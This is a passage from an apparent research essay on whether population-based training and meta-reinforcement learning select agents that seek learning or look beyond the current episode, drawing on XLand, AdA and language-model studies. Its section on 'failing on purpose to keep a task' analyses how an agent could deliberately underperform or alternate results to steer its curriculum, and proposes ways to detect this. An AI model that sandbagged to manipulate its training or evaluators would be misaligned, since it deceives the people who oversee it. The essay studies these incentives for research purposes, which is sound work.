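The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which here keeps an average reward for each action. When the learner repeats one action for a long time, that action's average comes mostly from steps that followed the same action, which can make cooperating look as good as defecting. In three of the five runs that the paper shows first, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Over 30 runs, 10 failed, but all of them began with a planted memory of defecting after a defection and with the previous action set to "cooperate". An outer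 loop is therefore not strictly necessary for cooperation to persist, but without this kind of contrived start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

### Predictions that make the next prediction easier

Krueger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test where the learner only makes predictions. It predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will have no variance on the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. A learner that minimized its total error over time would do this whenever that variance was above 0.25. Plain gradient descent passed the test by staying near 0, while large populations with copying often failed.

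To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to another copy of the environment after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Under population-based training, this hurts the cooperator twice, because it loses the benefit and a competitor gains it. In both tests, swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented the failures in Q-learning.

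Context swapping did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty recommenders trained there, each with its own audience, and the system copied the more accurate ones every ten steps without changing any settings. Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mixture of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Above an accuracy of about 60%, recommenders trained with copying changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping made no significant difference to the size or speed of these changes. The 20 audiences had become different from one another, so a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next.

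### Selecting for fast learners

The tests concern rewards that arrive later because the agent changed its environment. Applying them to learning progress requires inferring that an improvement in the agent's own weights can have the same role as a change in the environment. An agent that learns more during an interval will perform better at the end of it, so the outer loop will copy its weights more often, even if its reward has no term for progress.

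In the Baldwin effect, a related idea from evolutionary biology, natural selection favours individuals that are good at learning. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* stresses that offspring inherit the ability to learn a behaviour, not the behaviour itself, and that learning has disadvantages as well as benefits. In a stable environment, selection may therefore replace a learned behaviour with an instinct.

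*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) reports selection for fast learning in simulated animals. Each animal had an evolved body and a neural network that learned to control it from scratch. The best performer in each group of four at the end of training became the parent of an animal with a slightly altered body. After ten generations, the best animals needed on average half as long to reach a set level of performance. In one lineage, an eighth-generation animal reached its first ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time.

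Selection was based only on final performance, so learning speed improved without being a criterion. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to stable, energy-efficient bodies, which are easier to control and so improve both early learning and final performance. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) reports a similar trend in evolving robots. The average gain from learning (performance after learning minus performance before it) grew over the generations in both of the evolutionary methods it compared.

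XLand's copying differs from this because the copy also inherits what the other agent has already learned. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, compared the two kinds of inheritance in a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. In one version, offspring inherited only their parent's starting weights and had to learn each direction anew, and learning rates evolved to between 0.005 and 0.01. In the other, offspring inherited the learned weights, learning rates fell to 0.00001, and the agents learned only to run backwards.

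This counts against the inference that copying favours fast learners. An agent that inherits finished skills can do well without learning much, and a high learning rate may even damage those skills. Fernando and colleagues argue that population-based training, which also passes on learned weights, provides no incentive to develop a network that adapts easily to different tasks. But the experiment on direction had only two runs of each kind, and inheriting learned weights worked better on another task, where the target speed rose in small steps from one episode to the next. Fernando and colleagues conclude that starting afresh is better when tasks vary widely or change quickly. XLand's tasks varied widely, but its agents inherited learned weights.

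### The interval decides which learning pays

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent copying makes population-based training favour quick gains over better long-term results. Lowering the learning rate often improves performance at once, because the agent refines what it can already do. If the system compares agents soon afterwards, it copies those with low learning rates and discards others that might have found a better solution later. After several rounds, all the agents have low rates and resemble one another.

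This seems to contradict the finding that short intervals encourage agents to give up reward now for reward later, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma brings its reward after a single step, whereas learning a new skill can take millions. Suppose two agents start with a success rate of 40%. One refines its present method, reaches 46% within one interval and stays there. The other tries new methods, drops to 38% in the first interval and reaches 60% after four. A system that compares them after every interval copies the first agent and may overwrite the second before its success rate rises, while a system that waits four intervals copies the second. The best selection interval for learning progress would therefore probably be neither very short nor very long. With long intervals, the system copies agents less often, and the ordinary gradient has more time to remove any habit that lowers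 reward.

Doulazmi and colleagues address the trade-off by dividing the population into four groups that copy at different intervals, with the slowest copying once for every 50 times the fastest does. If an agent in a fast group falls behind one in a slower group, the algorithm may replace its weights and settings with those of the slower group's agent. The algorithm copies only weights from faster groups to slower ones, so the fast groups' low learning rates cannot spread. In simulated robot tasks, this method earned higher rewards in long runs than ordinary population-based training.

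They also found that copying can raise performance even when it tunes no settings, because it spreads the weights of agents that had a lucky run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) had noted a smaller gain of this kind. A copied agent may therefore have been lucky rather than quick to learn, so its success is weak evidence that its habits helped.

In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) select networks partly by how fast they improve. Part of the population still competes on present performance. For the rest, the system copies each network's weights, trains the copy further and records its learning curve. It then compares the parts of two curves where the networks performed about equally well, and favours the network that went on to reach the higher score. Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that, of two equally good networks trained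 with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the method reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for ordinary population-based training and 76.6% for a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule. It also learned faster and performed better on a selection of reinforcement learning tasks. The method uses learning progress to choose which weights to keep, but doesn't change the training tasks or the agent's reward.

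### From learning quickly to preferring to learn

An agent can learn quickly without preferring to learn. An experimenter can measure its capacity to learn quickly by how much it improves from a given amount of experience, and its preference for learning by which experiences it chooses and how much reward it gives up for them. A high learning rate gives an agent the capacity but has no effect on its choices once its weights are frozen. The simulated animals' bodies made learning easier, but this doesn't show that the animals preferred to learn. Neither result therefore demonstrates a disposition to seek capability.

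Selection could produce the preference if agents chose some of their own training experience, though this is a further inference. In the two-door example, suppose ten agents train in parallel and two of them usually take door 2, where they earn less reward but learn something that raises their scores on separate test tasks. If the system compares agents on those tasks, in each round it replaces the two worst agents with copies of agents that take door 2. Without gradient updates, all ten would usually take door 2 after four rounds. Between rounds, however, gradient updates push all the agents back towards door 1 and its reward of 0.9, so the preference survives only if copying spreads it faster than the updates remove it.

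Both pressures also acted in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying had the stronger effect in many of the large populations. But a cooperator keeps its advantage only while it cooperates, whereas a skill learned behind door 2 stays in the agent's weights. The agent could therefore return to door 1 and still do well on the test tasks, and selection would no longer favour choosing door 2. A lasting preference for door 2 would require a continuing supply of things to learn, as a lasting curiosity reward does.

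Which agents get copied also depends on how the system ranks them. If it ranked agents by the reward they earned at the doors, it would copy those that took door 1. Dalibard and Jaderberg's rule would favour door 2 more directly, because it selects for improvement itself. Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent partly chooses its training data, so a habit of entering instructive situations could raise its rate of improvement and help its weights survive. Dalibard and Jaderberg's experiments did not test for such a habit.

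*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to care about what happens after a training episode, generalises the point about outer loops. It describes a system that earns reward for each day's stamps, updates its weights every ten days and goes through a round of copying every 50 days. The copying can favour habits that increase reward over the whole 50 days. The essay adds that engineers who adjust a training set-up and keep the best version are also running an outer loop, though probably a weak one. By the same reasoning, engineers who keep whichever design learns fastest are selecting for the ability to learn.

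In a discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that such training would produce agents that repeat whatever behaviour led to stamps in the past, and that this behaviour need not include planning to get more. Another replies that training would select agents that can plan, because they would do better. The same disagreement applies to learning. If red boxes were always instructive during training, copying could spread a habit of opening them as easily as a general search for whatever is instructive.

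### Failing on purpose to keep a task

An agent with a teacher could also benefit from influencing which tasks it gets. *Non-myopia stories* mentions a language model whose performance determines which documents it sees next. By doing worse early on, the model might get easier documents later and improve its overall score. An agent might likewise fail a task on purpose so that its teacher keeps assigning it.

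Training on single episodes does not reinforce deliberately scoring low to keep an easy task. The return covers only the current episode, and the teacher chooses the next task after it ends. Under XLand's example thresholds, a single score above 450 in ten trials excludes a task as too easy. An agent that could score 800 might therefore hold itself to 440 to keep the task. If it did this during training, it would lose 360 in each episode, and the update would make holding back less likely. The benefit of easier practice would appear in later returns, which would not be credited to the earlier low scores.

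An outer loop that compared agents after many episodes could detect the benefit. Again by inference, whether it would favour deliberate failure depends on where it measures performance. If each agent is scored on its own training tasks, it can raise its score by getting easier tasks, much as the recommenders could by getting more predictable users. If all agents are scored on the same separate test tasks, easy practice is no advantage in itself. To gain an advantage, an agent has to use its influence to get training tasks that improve its skills, and it must not fail the test tasks too.

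When a teacher filters tasks by difficulty, an agent that wants instructive tasks usually does better by succeeding honestly than by failing deliberately, because the filter drops mastered tasks and makes room for harder ones. Deliberate failure would help mainly when a task was still worth practising after the agent could score above the filter's ceiling. An agent could more easily exploit a teacher that follows absolute learning progress, by alternating good and bad results.

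A variant of context swapping could separate the effects of influencing the teacher and learning quickly. Each agent would train on tasks that a teacher had selected for a different agent, and the pairing would change often. An agent that failed on purpose would pass any benefit to others, but a fast learner would keep its advantage because its skills are in its own weights. If a habit spread with fixed pairings and disappeared with changing ones, it had probably worked by influencing the teacher. The method might fail if the agents' abilities differed widely, because tasks selected for one agent would no longer suit another, as happened with the news audiences.

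### How closely XLand resembles the tests

XLand shares the main features of the tests. Its outer loop copies weights as well as settings, and it compares agents after a period of learning. Between comparisons, each agent's performance affects which tasks pass that agent's filter, and XLand does no swapping that would give the resulting benefits to other agents. Copying may therefore have spread a tendency to learn quickly or to attract useful tasks, even though the reward during the final three generations came only from the task.

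The conditions that made failure common in the tests were weaker or absent in XLand. XLand copied agents over hours, whereas copying in the tests was most effective at intervals of a few steps. XLand's agents also had large networks and a vast range of possible behaviours, while a policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, so cooperative learners were easy to find by chance. This matters because copying can spread a preference for learning only if some agent has already acquired one.

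In XLand, an agent could replace another only if it did at least as well on every validation measure. An agent that gave up reward on the validation tasks in order to learn would therefore risk losing the comparison, unless the sacrifice had already made it more skilled. Its observations also did not directly indicate whether an episode belonged to training or validation, so it would be hard for the agent to fail in one and succeed in the other.

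XLand's agents scored lower without population-based training, so it did affect the agents. But it also adjusted the task filter's thresholds and copied successful agents' weights to others, and either could explain the difference. To detect a preference for learning, DeepMind would have had to freeze the weights of agents trained with and without this copying, then compare how much reward each gave up for a chance to learn.

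## AdA and learning within an episode

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is the strongest candidate for an agent that learned to seek information without any reward for learning progress. The Adaptive Agents Team trained it in an extended version of XLand, where all of its reward came from the tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that the team had already trained. AdA may have copied some habits from that agent, which had learned from scratch by the same method, also without a reward for learning progress. The team did not use population-based training, but it did apply a weak form of outer selection by choosing the settings for its best agent based on how well agents scored after different numbers of attempts.

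### Trials, episodes and hidden rules

A trial is one attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the task resets. In training, each episode had one to six trials of the same task. AdA's memory carries over from trial to trial and clears only when the episode ends. AdA observes its latest reward, the number of trials remaining and the time until the last trial starts.

The new version of XLand adds production rules, which replace some objects with others when a condition holds. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch. Often the agent can see only part of a rule, or none of it. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world starts with none. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. A mistake can ruin the current trial, but the objects return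 in the next one, and AdA can still remember what happened.

With one or two trials, AdA tries combinations and comes across either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it repeats the solution more quickly and reliably. With eight trials, it scores close to as well on the last one as a copy DeepMind trained further on the test tasks.

AdA's training method is called black-box meta-reinforcement learning. Weight updates over many episodes gradually produce a network that can use its memory to learn quickly within a single episode, even after the weights are frozen. "Black-box" means that the fast learning procedure is found by training rather than written by a designer.

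### Why early learning pays

Suppose an agent knows a method that earns 0.3 per trial. It could instead spend one trial exploring, which earns nothing, and then earn 0.8 in every later trial. Over five trials, exploring earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the known method earns 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. With only one trial left, exploring earns 0 and the known method earns 0.3.

Because an episode covers several trials, the policy gradient also credits an action for reward earned in later trials. Under the same assumptions as in the two-door example, the gradient is +0.425 when five trials are left, which makes exploring more likely, and −0.075 when only one is left.

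The return over several trials already contains a payment for improvement. Let P<sub>j</sub> be the reward in trial j of an episode with k trials. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j = k\,P_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} (k-j+1)\,(P_j - P_{j-1})$$

The return counts each improvement once for every trial that benefits from it. In the example, the improvement of 0.8 after the first trial counts four times, which gives 3.2. An improvement after the last trial would add nothing. The return also rewards good performance from the start. An agent that earned 0.8 in all five trials would have a return of 4.0 without improving, whereas a reward for progress alone would give it nothing.

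Discounting weakens the incentive to explore. If reward arrives at the end of each trial, exploring gives a higher discounted return over five trials only if a reward keeps at least 38% of its value when delayed by one trial. AdA's trials last 75 to 300 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward keeps 47% of its value over 75 steps but only 5% over 300, so exploring would be worthwhile in the shortest trials but not in the longest.

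### The curriculum and what it contributed

An automated curriculum selected AdA's training tasks and left its reward alone. The Adaptive Agents Team compared two methods with uniform sampling.

No-op filtering adapts the filter from the original XLand. AdA and a control policy that does nothing each play every candidate task ten times, for one trial each time. The filter rejects the task if AdA earns at least 40% of the possible reward in more than five attempts, or if AdA's scores hardly vary. AdA must also beat the control policy at least once or do worse than it at least three times. The filter can therefore accept a task that gives reward from the start but on which AdA tends to lose reward by interfering. Practice on such a task should discourage needless experiments.

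The other method is Prioritized Level Replay, with a score that estimates regret rather than learning progress. The score is based on the error in AdA's predictions of its own return, and the team used only the error from the last trial. Errors are usually larger in earlier trials because the agent is still exploring, which does not mean its policy is poor. A large error in the last trial suggests that the agent still handles the task badly after it has had time to adapt.

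Both methods clearly beat uniform sampling, on the first trial as well as after several. Level replay also beat the filter, especially when the agent had many trials. These comparisons used one training run per method.

Memory and the variety of tasks mattered too:

- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back at stored experience did. Scores rose as the effective memory grew from 600 to 4,200 steps.
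- **More trials in training.** Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13. When the team raised the maximum to 24 trials and the memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps, agents kept improving over episodes of more than 30 minutes.
- **Task pool.** Scores were higher with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with 200 million. The gain was largest on the tasks where agents did worst, and larger models benefited more.

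With additional trials, AdA's last-trial score improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The team also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Each person first practised on 23 other tasks, then played each test task with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Both AdA and the people scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as they did. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores. They could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using one object to push two others together.

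### Information as a means or as an end

An agent that wants information only for the reward it brings should stop exploring when the information can no longer be used. In the example, let r be the reward per trial from the known method and n the number of trials left. This agent explores if 0.8(n − 1) is greater than rn. An agent that also values the information itself, by an amount w, explores if 0.8(n − 1) + w is greater than rn. The table shows the highest known reward that each agent would give up in order to explore:

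| Trials left | Information only as a means | Information also worth 0.2 in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two agents differ by w/n, so the difference is largest on the last trial. With five trials left, both would give up most of what they could earn and would be hard to tell apart. The test is therefore whether an agent that observes how many trials remain stops exploring on the last one.

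The experimenter has to rule out other reasons to explore on the last trial. AdA earns reward on every step that its goal is met, so a discovery five seconds into a 30-second trial can still earn it 25 seconds of reward. The trial should therefore end right after the choice. It should also include something unfamiliar, because the agent may otherwise have nothing left to discover by then.

An agent that ignores the countdown might also explore on the last trial by mistake. The experimenter could check this with a familiar action that reduces reward by 0.1 now and adds 0.5 in the next trial. If the agent stops taking this action on the last trial but still explores, it probably values the information for some reason other than later reward.

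### What AdA did when it had only one trial

The Adaptive Agents Team does not report this test, but it compared AdA's first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. A one-trial episode has no later trials that could benefit from exploration. If exploring reduced reward, an agent that explored only for later benefit should therefore have scored higher in one-trial episodes than in the first trial of eight-trial episodes. The scores were almost identical across the whole range of tasks.

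The team gives two possible explanations. The same behaviour may be best in both cases, or training may not have taught AdA to make the trade. AdA learned from the reward in every trial and discounted later reward, which could have made it short-sighted.

In many of these tasks, exploring and seeking reward are the same activity. In a test task called Two Doors, the goal object is hidden behind one of two large objects, and the agent has time to reach only one per trial. Either choice is a reasonable attempt to earn reward and also reveals where the goal object is, so the same policy is best whether one trial remains or eight.

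The result is also compatible with an agent that explores by habit, regardless of how many trials remain. Equal scores cannot rule this out, because they do not measure exploration directly. AdA never had more than six trials in an episode during training, so the countdown at the start of an eight-trial episode was unfamiliar. Comparing one trial with six would have been fairer.

AdA therefore learns within an episode, but these results do not show that it gives up reward to do so. Its first-trial score matched that of an agent trained only on single trials.

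### Agents that run out of time

The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment with much smaller networks. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained agents with memory to choose between two options. One always paid 0. The other had an average reward that changed from episode to episode and was usually close to −1 or spread widely around it, depending on the experiment. For a lifetime of T choices, the best number of exploratory choices is

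$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\Big]$$

Here μ is the uncertain option's average reward and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of it after exploring. Each exploratory choice lowers the total reward by 1 on average, but if the option is good, the agent gains reward over the remaining T − n choices. When the lifetime is too short or the rewards are too noisy, the best number of exploratory choices is zero.

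The trained agents largely followed this theory. Where exploring was worthwhile on average, they still tried the uncertain option in test episodes where it was always worse, so they gave up reward for information while their weights were frozen. But near the boundary between exploring and not exploring, 1,000 networks trained with the same reward and tasks but different starting weights split into a group that explored and a group that never did.

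Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger ones in places that varied. Agents trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward, while those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the larger rewards. When too little time remained to return to a distant reward, the agents switched to the small one nearby. They therefore took the remaining time into account, but both rewards were already familiar, so the switch was not a choice between reward and information.

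The agents did worse when the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime. An agent trained for a long lifetime might explore too much in a short one because it had learned a schedule suited to the longer lifetime.

### Language models that try again

Researchers have recently applied the same method to language models. The model attempts one task several times, with its earlier attempts in its context, and training rewards its results over the whole series.

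Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection that it could read on the next attempt. A success ended the series, and each further attempt reduced the value of a success by a factor of 0.6. The table compares this with the best ordinary method, which rewarded each attempt separately:

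| Task | First attempt: ordinary | First attempt: repeated | Within three: ordinary | Within three: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained on repeated attempts did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect if it gave up early success to gather information. Reward alone would be enough to produce this pattern. If a success is worth 1, 0.6 or 0.36 on the first, second or third attempt, repeated training scores about 0.60 on MineSweeper, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training, and 0.79 on Webshop, compared with 0.74.

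Some of the early deficit may also reflect less practice at first attempts. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but repeated training had only 8 first attempts at each task, compared with 24 in ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues also found that the model's sequences of actions varied less after either method than before training, but repeated training preserved some of the variety that ordinary training removed.

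Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three attempts. They then tested it on two unfamiliar games. On the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind puzzles, compared with 45% and 21% after ordinary training on the same five games.

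Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the model visited after failing:

| Training | Second attempt, after one failure | Third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| Repeated attempts | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Repeated training increased exploration, but ordinary training accounts for about 80% of the increase on the second attempt. The model still visited new states on its third and last attempt, but after two failures it knew no route to the goal, so it needed new states to earn any reward. The number of new states fell from 4.69 to 1.48. Because it fell by almost the same proportion after ordinary training, and fewer states were left to discover, the fall does not show that the model explored less because time was running out.

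Another approach rewards exploration directly. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), one group of language-model agents earned reward only for how much of an environment they covered, which is different from learning progress. These agents did better on tasks when they could explore first, as did agents trained on both exploration and tasks. Most agents trained only on tasks gained little from exploring first or did worse.

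A model can learn across attempts without any change to its weights. *Meta-TTL* (2026) searches for instructions that help a language model rewrite its own prompt between attempts. It counts later attempts more heavily, so a low score on the first attempt matters relatively little.

### A disposition to learn, or a longer view of reward

The argument for calling AdA's behaviour a learned disposition is that it is general. With its weights frozen, AdA still experiments in new tasks with unfamiliar rules. Useful information came in many forms during training, so a habit of approaching one kind of object would not have been enough. Trying every combination at random was also risky, because some led to dead ends. These conditions seemed more likely to produce a general tendency to look for information than a preference for signs or red boxes.

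But maximising reward over several trials predicts the same behaviour. Rentschler and Roberts tested this explanation in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) by removing the conditions it depends on one at a time. They trained a language model to choose among options or cross a grid, with no bonus for exploring. A score of 1 matched an agent that knew the best choices, and 0 matched random behaviour. In the grid, the model scored 0.670 when each layout lasted for 30 episodes on average and −0.050 when it lasted for one. With a quarter of the memory, it scored 0.120.

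Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory, but the scores are weaker evidence than this suggests. If every layout appears only once, information from one episode is useless in the next, so even an agent that explored constantly would score badly. The results show that exploration no longer helped, but the agent may still have been exploring. The layouts also changed at random times, so the agent could never know that it was in the last episode with a given layout.

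Rentschler and Roberts's most surprising result counts against both readings. When training ignored all reward after the current episode, the model still explored in the simple choice task, with little loss in score. They suggest that its reward estimates varied like random guesses about uncertain options, so it sometimes tried an option because that option currently looked best. Such an agent neither plans for later reward nor values information in itself. In the grid, however, ignoring reward from later episodes reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

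A training system can also reward an agent directly for behaviour that is useful only as a means to something else. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an outer process learns a reward function for an agent that trains over many episodes. The learned reward came to encourage the agent to seek information where this helped with the tasks. *MetaCURE* (2020) is designed to reward an exploration policy for experiences that help to identify the current task. AdA had no reward of either kind.

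The evidence so far favours the simpler reading, that AdA and the language models seek reward over a longer horizon. This explains why they explore when information is useful and why AdA switches to refining a solution once it has found one. Training also somewhat discouraged AdA from exploring in an episode's last trial. If episodes of one to six trials were equally common, 6 of every 21 trials were the last in their episode, and training would have made exploration less likely there when it reduced reward.

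An agent of this kind can still give up a lot of immediate reward to learn. With 13 trials left in the example, it would explore even if the known method earned 0.73 per trial and the best possible result was 0.8. The longer it expects to use what it learns, the more it behaves like an agent that values learning for its own sake.
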